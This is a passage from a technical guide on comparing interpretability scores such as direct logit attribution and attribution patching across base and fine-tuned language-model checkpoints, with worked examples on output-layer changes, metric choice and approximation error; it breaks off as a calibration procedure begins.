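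The last step is to compute the direct effect alongside DLA for every head in both checkpoints. This takes little compute, because removing a head's write from the stored final stream and repeating the normalization and unembedding requires no further pass through the layers. Where the two scores agree in each checkpoint, a change in DLA also means a change in the effect of removing the head. A head whose DLA is stable but whose direct effect has changed is like b. It may write the same thing as before, while the rest of the stream may respond more or less strongly to a change of scale.

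## Checking the output layer and the choice of metric

Fine-tuning can change every head's DLA score even if each head writes the same vector as before and the normalization scale stays the same, because it can change the readout direction u. This direction is the difference between the two answer tokens' unembedding columns, with the final normalization gains folded in. A change in the output layer also affects some metrics much more than others, so it makes sense to check the output layer and the choice of metric together.

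### Shifts, rescalings and rotations

Adding the same vector to every unembedding column shifts all the logits at a given position by the same amount, so it can change a head's score for a single logit but not for the difference between two logits. In the earlier four-dimensional example, the head's centred write is (1, 0, −1, 0) and the scale is 2. If the column for "Mary" is (1, 1, −1, 0) and the column for "John" is (0, 1, 1, 0), the head's DLA is 1 for the "Mary" logit and −0.5 for the "John" logit, a difference of 1.5. If training then adds (2, 0, 0, 0) to every column, the two scores become 2 and 0.5. The head now appears to promote "John" as well, but the difference is still 1.5 and the model's predictions are the same. A researcher who needs single-token scores can remove any common shift by subtracting the average column from every column in each checkpoint.

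Multiplying the unembedding by a positive number t leaves the top token unchanged but multiplies every logit-difference score from DLA, activation patching, attribution patching or path patching by t. Multiplying the final gain by t has the same effect if the final biases are also multiplied by t. Because the factor is the same for every head, plotting one checkpoint's scores against the other's gives a straight line through the origin with slope t. A smaller normalization scale produces the same line for DLA on a single prompt, so the line alone doesn't show that the output layer is the cause.

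Training can also rotate the unembedding columns of particular tokens. If only the column for "Mary" rotates, scores change only for metrics that involve "Mary", so it helps to repeat the comparison with several pairs of names. If a head's score falls for one pair but not for others, the head may be unchanged and the columns may have rotated, or the head may have become worse at copying one particular name. Telling these apart requires measuring the head's output and the columns separately.

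### Splitting a change in DLA

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) includes both the final gain and the scale in its DLA scores, and a change in a score of this form splits exactly into four parts. Let c, u and s be the centred write, readout direction and scale in the base model, and let c′, u′ and s′ be their values after fine-tuning. Suppose that

- c = (1, 0, −1, 0), u = (1, 0, −2, 0) and s = 2, which gives a DLA of 1.5;
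- c′ = (2, 0, −1, −1), u′ = (2, 1, 0, 0) and s′ = 2.5, which gives a DLA of 1.6.

| Part of the change | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Write | (c′ − c) · u / s | +0.5 |
| Readout direction | c · (u′ − u) / s | −0.5 |
| Scale | c · u × (1/s′ − 1/s) | −0.3 |
| Interaction | total change minus the other three | +0.4 |
| Total | c′ · u′ / s′ − c · u / s | +0.1 |

This head's write and the readout direction both changed considerably, even though its DLA scores are almost the same. The interaction term is positive mainly because the readout turned towards the direction in which the write grew.

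The split depends on the starting point. If the researcher starts from the fine-tuned model and restores one factor at a time to its base value, the write accounts for +0.8 of the change, the readout for 0 and the scale for −0.4, with an interaction of −0.3. Averaging over all six orders of changing the three factors removes the interaction term and gives 0.67 for the write, −0.23 for the readout and −0.33 for the scale. The average is a convenient summary, but a large interaction is informative, so it is better to report both splits.

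Published results on the indirect-object task show why the split is needed. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the task, which raised its mean logit difference from 3.55 to 11.56 after 3 epochs and to 26.83 after 100. Over the first 3 epochs, the direct logit attribution of head 10 in layer 10 rose from 0.4 to 1.8. They interpret this as amplification, in which existing heads perform their existing functions more strongly and some backup heads become Name Mover Heads. If a uniform rescaling of the logits had caused the whole increase in logit difference over those 3 epochs, the head's score would have risen to about 1.3. The other 0.5 must come from another change, but the first 0.9 of the rise could have come from the output layer, the scale or the heads.

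Another experiment by Chhabra and colleagues is stronger evidence that the heads themselves changed. They inserted the fine-tuned heads' attention patterns into the original model, and its logit difference increased. The model still used its original unembedding, so a change in the output layer cannot explain the increase. But the result does not show what share of the threefold growth came from the heads.

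They also measured the logit difference on this task in GPT-2 small models fine-tuned on other data. It was 3.46 after training on WikiText, 4.5 after mathematical text, 5.39 after instruction data, and 13.51 after a mixture of children's stories and examples of the task. The scales of raw scores from these models would therefore differ almost fourfold.

### One head under four metrics

The metric can determine whether a head appears to gain or lose importance, as a two-token example shows. Suppose the logit difference is 2, so the correct token has probability 0.881, and one head supplies 0.5 of that difference. Fine-tuning then doubles the unembedding (t = 2) and changes nothing else. The logit difference becomes 4 and the probability 0.982.

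In the table, the gradient is the rate at which the metric rises with the *original* logit difference that a write adds. It is t for the logit difference, t(1 − p) for the log probability and t·p(1 − p) for the probability. The removal columns give the size of the change when the head's write is removed and the normalization scale is held fixed. The KL divergence measures how far the whole output distribution has moved from the clean one. It is the average log ratio of the clean probability to the new one, weighted by the clean probabilities.

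| Metric | Gradient, t = 1 | Gradient, t = 2 | Removal, t = 1 | Removal, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Log probability of the correct token | 0.119 | 0.036 | 0.074 | 0.030 |
| Probability of the correct token | 0.105 | 0.035 | 0.063 | 0.029 |
| KL divergence from the clean output | 0 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.012 |

The head writes exactly the same vector in both checkpoints, but its logit-difference score doubles, while its gradient score falls about 3.3-fold for log probability and threefold for probability. The probability-based scores fall because the confident model has little probability left to gain, so each further unit of logit difference raises probability and log probability by less.

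For log probability, the direction of the change varies between prompts. If the original logit difference is 0.5 instead of 2, doubling the unembedding raises the gradient from 0.378 to 0.538. Doubling raises the gradient when the original logit difference is below about 0.9 and lowers it otherwise. An average over easy and hard prompts can therefore go up or down depending on the mixture, even if fine-tuning has only rescaled the logits.

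All these scores correctly measure the effect on their own metric. Log probability is appropriate for measuring how much a head reduces the model's loss. The logit difference is easier to correct when checking whether a head still does the same job, because a rescaled unembedding multiplies it by the same factor for all heads and prompts, and dividing by the clean-corrupted gap removes that factor.

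### Evidence on metric choice

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared metrics within single models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one test, they gave GPT-2 XL factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and restored its MLP outputs in windows of five layers. They compared the total effect at the last subject token with the total effect at the middle subject tokens.

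| How they corrupted the subject | Last-to-middle ratio, probability | Last-to-middle ratio, logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced it with a similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise to its embeddings | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With the noise, which position matters more depends on which of the two metrics is used. If the two checkpoints are scored with different metrics, their scores therefore can't support a claim that fine-tuning moved a computation from one token to another.

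Probability can also miss heads that work against the correct answer. On the indirect-object task, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. One of the two Negative Name Mover Heads scored −0.022, which did not reach the detection threshold of −0.027 (two standard deviations below the mean). The logit difference detected both heads. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005 and the probability metric missed both heads.

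This floor is a particular problem when comparing checkpoints because it changes with the model's confidence. In a two-token choice, doubling the logits reduces a corrupted-run probability of 0.03 to about 0.001. The largest possible negative score then shrinks by a factor of about 30, so a negative head could disappear from the results even if its output stays the same.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because it is unaffected by heads that raise the logits of all names equally. They also consider KL divergence reasonable, since it covers the whole vocabulary. This is useful after fine-tuning, which may lead a model to begin its answer with a word that is neither name. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" would not show this change, so a researcher should also record the total probability of the two answer tokens in each checkpoint.

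### How much post-training changes confidence

Confidence often changes a lot while accuracy changes little. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on three multiple-choice tests. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities over the answer options, scaled so that 1 means all options are equally likely. This entropy fell in all nine comparisons. The table shows two of them on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and one on ARC-Easy, a school science test.

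| Model and test | Accuracy, base to instruct | Entropy, base to instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 71.8% to 71.7% | 0.430 to 0.131 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 59.6% to 59.7% | 0.680 to 0.328 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 82.2% to 82.2% | 0.188 to 0.173 |

The drop ranges from 8% to about 70% in these three cases, so there is no standard correction for instruction-tuned models. The entropies also don't show which part of the network causes the drop. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports lower uncertainty after instruction tuning in all 12 of its model-task comparisons, including mathematics, coding and story writing.

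Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, but there is evidence that it sharpens some predictions more than others. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) measures the entropy of the first generated token, which depends only on the prompt and so avoids scoring each model on its own text. Entropy fell with training and ended substantially lower for a high-reward group of training examples than for a low-reward group. If the sharpening differs between prompts, a single value of t cannot correct all the scores, and heads that matter mainly on the prompts with the most sharpening will appear to gain importance over the others.

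### Whether training changed the output layer

Confidence can rise without any change in the unembedding, so a researcher should compare the unembedding weights directly, which requires no forward pass. The researcher first folds in the gains and subtracts the average column. For each pair of answer tokens, the researcher then computes the ratio of the lengths of u in the two checkpoints and the cosine between the two u vectors. If the length ratio is the same for every pair and the cosines are near 1, this indicates a rescaling. Lower cosines for some pairs indicate rotation.

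This check takes a minute for many LoRA fine-tunes. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small additions to selected matrices, often only those in the attention layers and MLPs. When only those are trained, both checkpoints have the same final gain and unembedding, so the readout part of any DLA change is exactly zero. Some LoRA configurations also train the output layer, so it is necessary to read the list of trained modules or compare the matrices.

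Full post-training usually changes nearly every weight tensor. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, found that none of the 291 weight tensors in Llama-3.1-8B was identical in the base and instruction-tuned versions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 2 of 339 were identical, both small bias vectors. The unembedding therefore changed in both models, although these counts do not measure the size of the change.

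Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, found the unembedding's leading singular vectors, the directions in which it stretches its input most, and listed the tokens most strongly associated with each. The lists were virtually identical in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, but several changed substantially in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Miyashita's conclusion that Gemma's post-training left the output layer unchanged is too strong, because the analysis covers only the top 30 of 2,304 directions, and a small rotation of one name's column would hardly affect them. The finding for Qwen may also be exaggerated. Many of its leading singular values are close together, so a small change in the matrix can mix the corresponding singular vectors and produce quite different token lists.

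Comparisons between pretraining steps need more care than comparisons before and after fine-tuning. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) tracks the embedding and unembedding matrices in models that keep the two separate. By the first saved checkpoint of Pythia-1B, the cosine similarity to the initial values had fallen to about 0.79 for the unembedding and 0.92 for the embedding. In two OLMo models, the unembedding also changed more than the embedding early in training. A head's early rise in DLA may therefore partly reflect changes in the unembedding.

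If a model ties its embedding and unembedding, as GPT-2 does, changing a token's unembedding column also changes the vector that the token adds to the residual stream at the start. The common shift described above is then no longer harmless, because it also alters the input to the first layer. To test the effect of the output layer alone, a researcher has to give the output its own copy of the matrix and modify only that copy.

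### Matching prompts and answer tokens

Instruction-tuned models normally receive text in a chat template, which surrounds each message with special marker tokens. If a base model is scored on plain text and its instruction-tuned version on templated text, both the weights and the input differ. Using the same plain text for both isolates the effect of the weights, but that input may be unfamiliar to the instruction-tuned model and may miss the behaviour that training changed. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B. Their activations had similar structure on web text, but the similarity was much lower in the later layers when the prompts contained instructions.

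Both comparisons are therefore worth running. Zhou (2026) ran both in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, which studies how much the changes that post-training makes to late layers depend on its changes to earlier ones. In five pairs of models, Zhou combined the early layers of one checkpoint with the late layers of the other. At a position where the two models preferred different tokens, the metric was the logit of the instruction-tuned model's token minus the logit of the base model's token. With plain prompts and the same preceding text for both models, switching to the instruction-tuned late layers raised this metric by 0.76 logits after the base model's early layers and by 2.44 after the instruction-tuned ones, a difference of 1.68. The difference was 1.51 with text that the instruction-tuned model had generated in its own format, and 1.49 with text that the base model had generated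 in its own format. The prompt format thus affected the size of the result by about 10% but not its direction.

The template can also change which token is the right answer. After "gave a drink to", the answer is usually a name token with a leading space, but at the start of a chat reply it is usually the same name without the space. The two tokens have separate vocabulary entries and unembedding columns. A chat model may also begin with a phrase such as "The answer is", and then its first token does not measure the task. Supplying the start of the reply, so that a name must come next, avoids this problem.

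The wrong-answer token has to match as well. In another experiment, Zhou trained pairs of models to give identical responses to two kinds of cue, ordinary instructions and invented codes. Zhou first used the base model's most likely alternative as the wrong answer for each prompt, but the two cues produced the same alternative in only 2 of 468 cases. Zhou then used a neutral prompt to choose one shared alternative for each case. For Qwen3-4B, the difference between the two kinds of training was 5.56 logits with the shared alternative but only 2.15 with the correct token's logit alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, the choice of metric hardly mattered, with differences of 4.18 and 4.13 logits.

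Answers should also be single tokens in both checkpoints. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which compares explanations between different language models, notes that projecting onto the unembedding is exact (up to rounding) for single-token labels. Combining several tokens into one answer makes the projection approximate and changes the scale of the scores.

### Reading both checkpoints through one unembedding

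If the output layer has changed, a researcher can correct for this by using the base model's final gain and unembedding for both checkpoints. In the four-part example, holding the readout and the scale at their base values gives the head a score of 1.5 before fine-tuning and 2.0 afterwards. The increase of 0.5 is the write part of the split. The correction also works for patching, because replacing the unembedding leaves the earlier layers unchanged. If the unembedding is tied to the embedding, the researcher needs to separate them first.

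However, a shared readout measures only the part of a write that lies along the chosen direction. Using the fine-tuned model's readout for both checkpoints, again with the base scale, gives scores of 1.0 and 2.0. The write has grown as measured by either readout, but one gives twice the increase of the other.

At worst, a shared readout can make a head look as if it has stopped working when its effect on the output hasn't changed. For example, if we rotate the entire residual stream of an RMSNorm model with its gains folded in by 90 degrees, and adjust every matrix that reads or writes it, the outputs stay the same because the rotation preserves lengths and angles. A head that wrote (3, 0) with the readout (1, 0) now writes (0, 3) with the readout (0, 1). The rotated model's readout still gives 3 before dividing by the scale, but the base model's readout gives 0.

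Ordinary post-training does not seem to rotate the residual stream as a whole. Zhou fitted the single rotation that best aligned each pair's activations, and applying it changed the main result only from 1.609 to 1.615 logits. The choice of output layer also mattered little. The result was 1.680 when all combinations of layers used the instruction-tuned model's output layer and 1.704 when they used the base model's. This comparison is the most direct support for a shared readout, but the result is a difference between two differences, averaged over many prompts, so opposite errors could cancel. Scores of individual heads may depend more on the readout.

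Wang's experiments also tested compatibility by putting base-model layers between the instruction-tuned model's embedding and output layer. In five model pairs, every layer was replaced. Four of these pairs kept at least 95% of their scores on all four benchmarks, while Mistral-7B fell to 87% on one. Benchmark accuracy can stay the same when the logit scale changes, so these figures show only that the output layer could still decode the answers. Llama-3.2-1B was less compatible. When Wang moved all its layers towards their base values but kept the instruction-tuned embedding and output layer, the loss on ordinary text rose by about 2.7 nats, a very large increase. Changing only the last layer raised the loss by about as much. This suggests that the last layer and the output layer had adapted to each other, which makes a shared readout misleading.

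The tuned lens learns a map for each layer that converts intermediate activations into a form the unembedding can decode. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that maps trained on the base model LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it. The transferred lens used Vicuna's own unembedding, so this result shows that the intermediate activations stayed compatible but doesn't support using one unembedding for both models. *Silent Dissent* (2026) more cautiously refits its lens on the instruction-tuned Gemma model and keeps the base model's lens as a secondary check.

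A shared readout is most useful for finding what fine-tuning added to the activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) subtracts a base model's activations from those of its fine-tuned version on unrelated web text and averages the differences. It then converts these averages to tokens, partly by applying the final normalization and unembedding, and recovers words related to the fine-tuning topic, such as cake baking. Because the same readout is applied to the whole difference, the words cannot come from a mismatch between two output layers. However, the normalization removes the size of the difference, so the method identifies the topic of the change but not its strength.

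For scores, researchers can test whether a shared readout is safe for a given pair of checkpoints by running the fine-tuned model with the base model's final gain and unembedding, then measuring accuracy and logit difference on the task. If accuracy holds and the logit difference changes by about the factor expected from the lengths of u, the base readout still fits the fine-tuned activations. If the logit difference falls from 6 to 1, for example, while the fine-tuned model performs well with its own output layer, low DLA scores through the base readout do not show that the fine-tuned model's heads have stopped contributing. In that case each checkpoint needs its own readout, and the split can show only the combined change in the write and the readout.

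## Checking the gradient approximation in each checkpoint

Training can change the error of an attribution patching estimate without changing the effect it estimates. Suppose that patching a head changes the logit difference by 1.0 in both the base and the fine-tuned model, but attribution patching gives 1.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. Each estimate is off by only 20%, but comparing them makes it look as if the head lost a third of its effect. The error cancels in the difference between the two scores only if it is the same number of logits in both checkpoints, and in their ratio only if it is the same percentage.

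### Where the error comes from

Let a be a head's activation before patching, and let δ be the inserted activation minus a. If M is the metric as a function of this one activation, a Taylor expansion gives

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

The left side is the exact patching effect, and the first term on the right is the attribution patching estimate. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of M, so the second term reflects how the gradient changes as the activation moves along δ. In the earlier example, the metric is the square of an activation that rises from 1 to 3. The estimate is 4, the second term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4 and the remainder is 0, which add up to the true change of 8.

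The error changes when writes grow unevenly, but not when a function-preserving rewrite multiplies every write by k, because δ then grows by a factor of k while H shrinks by a factor of k². Suppose one head's activation difference grows by a factor of 1.4, about as much as the attention output matrices grew in the reasoning models He and Cao examined, while the gradient and Hessian stay the same. The estimate then grows by a factor of 1.4 and the second-order term by a factor of 1.96. If they were 1.0 and −0.3 before, the estimate rises by 40%, while the exact effect rises by only 16%, from 0.70 to about 0.81.

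Saturated attention can cause much larger errors. For example, a head might give "Mary" an attention weight w and one uninformative token the rest, in a model whose logit difference is 4w. With two positions, the softmax makes w = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x is the attention score of "Mary" minus that of the other token. The corrupted query gives x = 0. The clean query gives x = 2 in the base model and x = 4 after fine-tuning sharpens the head's attention. The table shows the size of the effect of swapping the clean and corrupted queries, which is the same in both directions in this small model.

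| Score for the query | Base (x = 2) | Fine-tuned (x = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 1.52 | 1.93 |
| Estimate, gradient from the clean run | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Estimate, gradient from the corrupted run | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The exact effect rises by 27%. One estimate falls by two thirds and the other doubles, because the softmax is nearly flat at x = 4 and steepest at x = 0. Kramár and colleagues found this kind of failure in Pythia-12B, where attribution patching gave low ranks to many queries and keys with large exact effects. In many of these cases, the replacement changed an attention weight considerably.

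The metric can saturate too. With probability as the metric in the earlier two-token example, the gradient estimate initially captures 83% of the effect of removing the head's write. After the unembedding doubles, it captures only 60%. With the logit difference as the metric, the estimate is exact before and after the doubling if the normalization scale is held fixed.

Training can change the curvature of the layers between a head and the metric, even if the head and the metric stay the same. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, attribute most of the approximation error to these later layers. They compared the curvature of the whole network's response to a change in an MLP neuron with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. The two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04), and the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger. Fine-tuning only the late layers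 can therefore change the error for an early head whose weights never changed. In GPT-2 small, the Hessian varied much more along the patch for heads in the first layer than for heads in the last, so early heads need the most checking there. Gemma-2-2B showed no clear trend with depth.

### The reliability score and the Hessian correction

Zhang and Wang's reliability score flags doubtful estimates without running the exact patch. It is the size of the second-order term relative to the estimate:

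R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimate|).

A score of 0.1 means the omitted second-order term is 10% of the estimate, while a score near 1 means it could cancel the estimate or double it. Computing Hδ doesn't require the full Hessian. A first backward pass computes the gradient and keeps the computation differentiable, and a second pass differentiates the dot product of that gradient and δ.

Zhang and Wang tested whether the score could identify estimates with a relative error above 50%, using 3,600 attention heads and MLP neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of these estimates, but it also flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had such an error. In a separate test on the same model, the threshold flagged only 7% of components. The score is therefore better for choosing which components to measure exactly than for concluding that an estimate is wrong.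 A change in the number of flagged heads between checkpoints is only a warning that the approximation's accuracy may have changed.

A low score does not guarantee a small error either, because the score ignores the remainder. In the attention example, with the gradient from the clean run, R is 0.76 in the base model and 1.93 in the fine-tuned model. The actual errors are 0.81 and 5.8 times the estimate, respectively. The score correctly ranks the fine-tuned model's estimate as worse but understates its error.

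The researcher can correct the estimate by adding ½ δᵀHδ from the same calculation. If δ is too large for one expansion, they can divide it into K equal steps and recompute the gradient and the second-order term at the start of each. The bound on the remaining error then shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

Zhang and Wang compared these estimates with exact patching on the five heads with the largest exact effects for each prompt set. The error below is the mean absolute error on those heads as a percentage of the range of the exact scores. The metric was the log probability of the correct token.

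| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |

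The one-step correction more than doubled the error for Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task. Zhang and Wang explain that the activation differences there are too large for a second-order expansion, so the correction overshoots. If fine-tuning enlarges these differences, the correction could reduce the error in the base model but increase it in the fine-tuned one, so its accuracy needs checking in both.

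The paper also reports that one step reduces the median error over all attention heads by 72% to 90%, but most of those heads have small effects. For the top five heads, the reduction was 34% in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task and between 4% and 17% on factual recall in five models. Some of the remaining error may come from something other than curvature. Averaging the gradient at more points between a head's two activations should converge on the exact effect, but for Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task the error was 17.26% with 10 points and 18.47% with 35.

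Attribution patching can greatly underestimate a head's effect. In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 had an exact effect of 0.765 on the indirect-object task, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174, which ranked the head 27th. The reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold, and the one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. If fine-tuning made the network's response to this head more linear, the head's attribution score could rise more than fourfold while its exact effect stayed the same.

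None of these experiments compares two checkpoints of one model. They show that errors can be large enough to reverse a conclusion about a head, and that the size of the error depends heavily on the task. In Pythia-410M, it was 22% on one task and 69% on another. A base model and its fine-tuned version share an architecture and usually much of their computation, so their errors may be more alike than those of GPT-2 and Pythia. But similar averages would not be enough to establish this, since the average absolute error can be 20% in both checkpoints even if a particular head is overestimated in one and underestimated in the other.

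### What the other remedies repair

AtP*, the improved method that Kramár and colleagues propose, has one fix for saturated attention and one for cancellation. For a query, the researcher recomputes the attention weights from the corrupted query and the clean keys, then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of the metric with respect to them:

(weights with the corrupted query − clean weights) · gradient with respect to the weights.

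The only approximation left is in the steps after the softmax. In the attention example those steps are linear, so this fix gives the exact effects, 1.52 and 1.93. The one-step Hessian correction gives 1.48 and 0.83. The first value is nearly right, but the second is less than half the true effect because the curvature at x = 4 contains little information about the steep part of the curve. Keys need a similar calculation, and the fix for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

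As an example of cancellation, suppose a head's direct effect is 2.0 and its indirect effect through later layers is −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large in magnitude, the estimated total is 0.02, and if it is 10% too small, the estimated total is 0.38. Going from the first error to the second between checkpoints would make the score 19 times as large.

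AtP* reduces this problem with GradDrop. It sets the gradient through one layer to zero, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this for every layer. It then sums the absolute values of the results and divides by the number of layers minus one. If the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect in the example passes through one of them, GradDrop gives 0.20 and 0.53, a ratio of under 3 instead of 19. However, it would give 0.36 even if every gradient estimate were exact, whereas the true total is 0.2. GradDrop is therefore useful for finding heads that attribution patching has missed, but it can't replace exact scores in a comparison of checkpoints.

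EAP-IG's averaging of the gradient deals with saturation. With m points along the path, z for the input embeddings and c for a component's activation, the score is

(c_corrupted − c_clean) · (1/m) × [∇M(z₁) + … + ∇M(z_m)],

where each gradient is with respect to c, and z_k = z_clean + (k/m)(z_corrupted − z_clean). For a connection between two components, c is the sender's write and the gradient is with respect to the receiver's input. In the attention example, averaging the gradient at the midpoints of five equal intervals of x gives 1.53 and 1.93, nearly the exact values.

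In a full model, though, the inputs to all components change together along this path, so EAP-IG does not estimate the effect of patching one component alone. Suppose that M = a × b, and that both activations are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching a alone has an effect of −1. The gradient with respect to a is b, which averages ½ along the path, so EAP-IG approaches −0.5 for a as m grows. If training changes the model to M = (a + b)/2, the outputs on the two prompts are still 1 and 0 and EAP-IG still gives −0.5, but the exact effect has halved to −0.5. More points cannot remove this discrepancy. (Resampling the prompts can also change EAP-IG scores, so small differences need a separate test.)

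The Hessian correction has a similar problem if a single product Hδ includes the activation differences of all components, a shortcut that Zhang and Wang describe for large models. The correction for a then includes its interaction with b. In the first version of the example, attribution patching gives the exact effect of a, −1, but the shortcut changes it to −0.5. A separate product for each head avoids this but takes more compute.

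*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) studies patches to part of an activation, and its theory uses the gradient at the midpoint between the unpatched and patched states. For a single head, the midpoint gradient removes the second-order error, because ∇M(a + δ/2) · δ includes the second-order term ½ δᵀHδ. But it requires a forward and a backward pass for each head, while computing the head's exact effect requires only a single forward pass.

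Three further methods change how gradients are passed back or where they are taken. GIM changes the backward pass through the softmax, where redistribution of attention can make gradients understate a component's importance. Li and Subramani explain that RelP's relevance signal preserves the total attribution from one layer to the next and needs only one backward pass. EAP-GP also addresses saturation, and Zhang and Wang credit both it and RelP with finding more faithful circuits, meaning sets of components that better reproduce the model's behaviour. A circuit can be more faithful even if the effect sizes for individual heads are inaccurate. In Li and Subramani's tests, RelP and EAP-IG circuits for the same task overlapped so little that at least one method must have chosen top components quite different from those exact patching would choose.

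### Whether local fixes are enough

Zhang and Wang argue that AtP* and GIM are structurally incomplete because they address the nonlinearity next to the patched component, while most of the error arises further downstream. GIM's error on the top five heads was larger than that of plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. In GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, it was 54.71%, compared with 18.07% for plain attribution patching. Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm did not improve attribution patching, which is also consistent with several nonlinearities contributing to the error.

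But the local fixes look better in another experiment in the same paper. On 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, with errors summarized over all components, both fixes reduced the error for attention heads by a third or more. They hardly helped for MLP neurons, which were measured before the activation function.

| Method | Error, attention heads | Error, MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 4.4% | 35.2% |
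| AtP* | 2.9% | 33.8% |
| GIM | 2.6% | 31.4% |
| Hessian correction | 1.0% | 11.7% |

Part of the disagreement comes from patching different activations. Kramár and colleagues' attention fix recomputes the softmax for queries and keys, which feed directly into it. Zhang and Wang patched head outputs, which come after the head's own softmax, so the fix could correct little of the error. They also wrote their own version of AtP* and describe its two steps differently from Kramár and colleagues. Their result therefore doesn't show that recomputing the softmax fails for queries and keys. Their case is stronger for head outputs, where the error has to come from later components. A comparison of which tokens heads attend to should use the attention fix, while a comparison of head outputs needs the Hessian correction or exact patching.

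### Learning the error from exact measurements

Guided-AP, which Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) introduced in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, makes no assumption about the source of the error. On a single prompt, it patches a small representative sample of components exactly and adds the median difference between their exact and estimated effects to the estimates of all unmeasured components. It uses the rest of its computing time for exact measurements of the components with the largest estimates. On MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to measure the components with the largest estimates.

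The sample needs to be representative because errors among the top-ranked components are poor predictors of errors elsewhere. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from only the components with the largest estimates and applied it to the rest, the average error nearly doubled on two of the three tasks.

Averaging over more prompts does not solve the problem. Across two models and three tasks, Zhang and colleagues averaged each attention head's estimated effect over 100 prompts and compared it with the exact average. The heads' errors mostly had the same sign, and the absolute value of the mean error was 81% to 96% of the mean absolute error. Such a bias could shift many heads' scores in the same direction between checkpoints. If the estimates are 0.02 too high in the base model and 0.01 too low in the fine-tuned one, every unchanged head will appear to have lost 0.03.

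Guided-AP can also learn a separate correction for each head from earlier prompts of the same task. This reduced the error in the averages by 75% to 79% on factual recall, but increased it by 52% on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimate was large. For checkpoint comparisons, a researcher should choose the prompts for exact measurements independently of the estimates and fit the correction separately in each checkpoint. Applying the base model's correction to the fine-tuned model would assume that the error had stayed the same, which the check is meant to test.

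### Why a high correlation is not enough

*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching in Llama-3.1-70B on completing abstract patterns such as AAABAAA. The Pearson correlation over all heads was 0.983, and the two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads. But the Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the heads, was 0.60.

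These results are compatible because a few heads with large effects can dominate a Pearson correlation, while in a Spearman correlation the thousands of heads with effects near zero each count as much as those few. Attribution patching was reliable here for finding the most important heads but not for ordering the rest. A claim that fine-tuning moved a head from 900th to 400th place would need exact measurements.

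Neither correlation measures whether the estimates have the right size. If every estimate were half the exact effect, both correlations would be 1. If the estimates were exact in the base model and half the true size in the fine-tuned one, both checkpoints would pass a correlation test, yet every unchanged head would seem to have lost half its effect. Pinier and colleagues checked attribution patching on one model and used it to rank heads within each of 16 others, some of them instruction-tuned. Ranking heads within a model is safer than comparing magnitudes between models, but they note that their check doesn't establish the same accuracy in the other models.

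### A calibration procedure

Exact patching may be fast enough for attention heads, so it is worth checking first whether the approximation is necessary. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements in Qwen3-8B in about 14 seconds, on one task with short prompts. At that rate, patching all 1,152 heads on 100 prompts would take about 17 minutes per checkpoint. They ran Hessian-vector products one at a time but exact measurements in batches, so one product took as long as about 15 exact measurements. Estimates are more useful for neurons, individual token positions and connections, which are far more numerous. The graph that Zhang and Wang used for GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections.

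If exact patching of every head is too expensive, a researcher can calibrate the estimates as follows.

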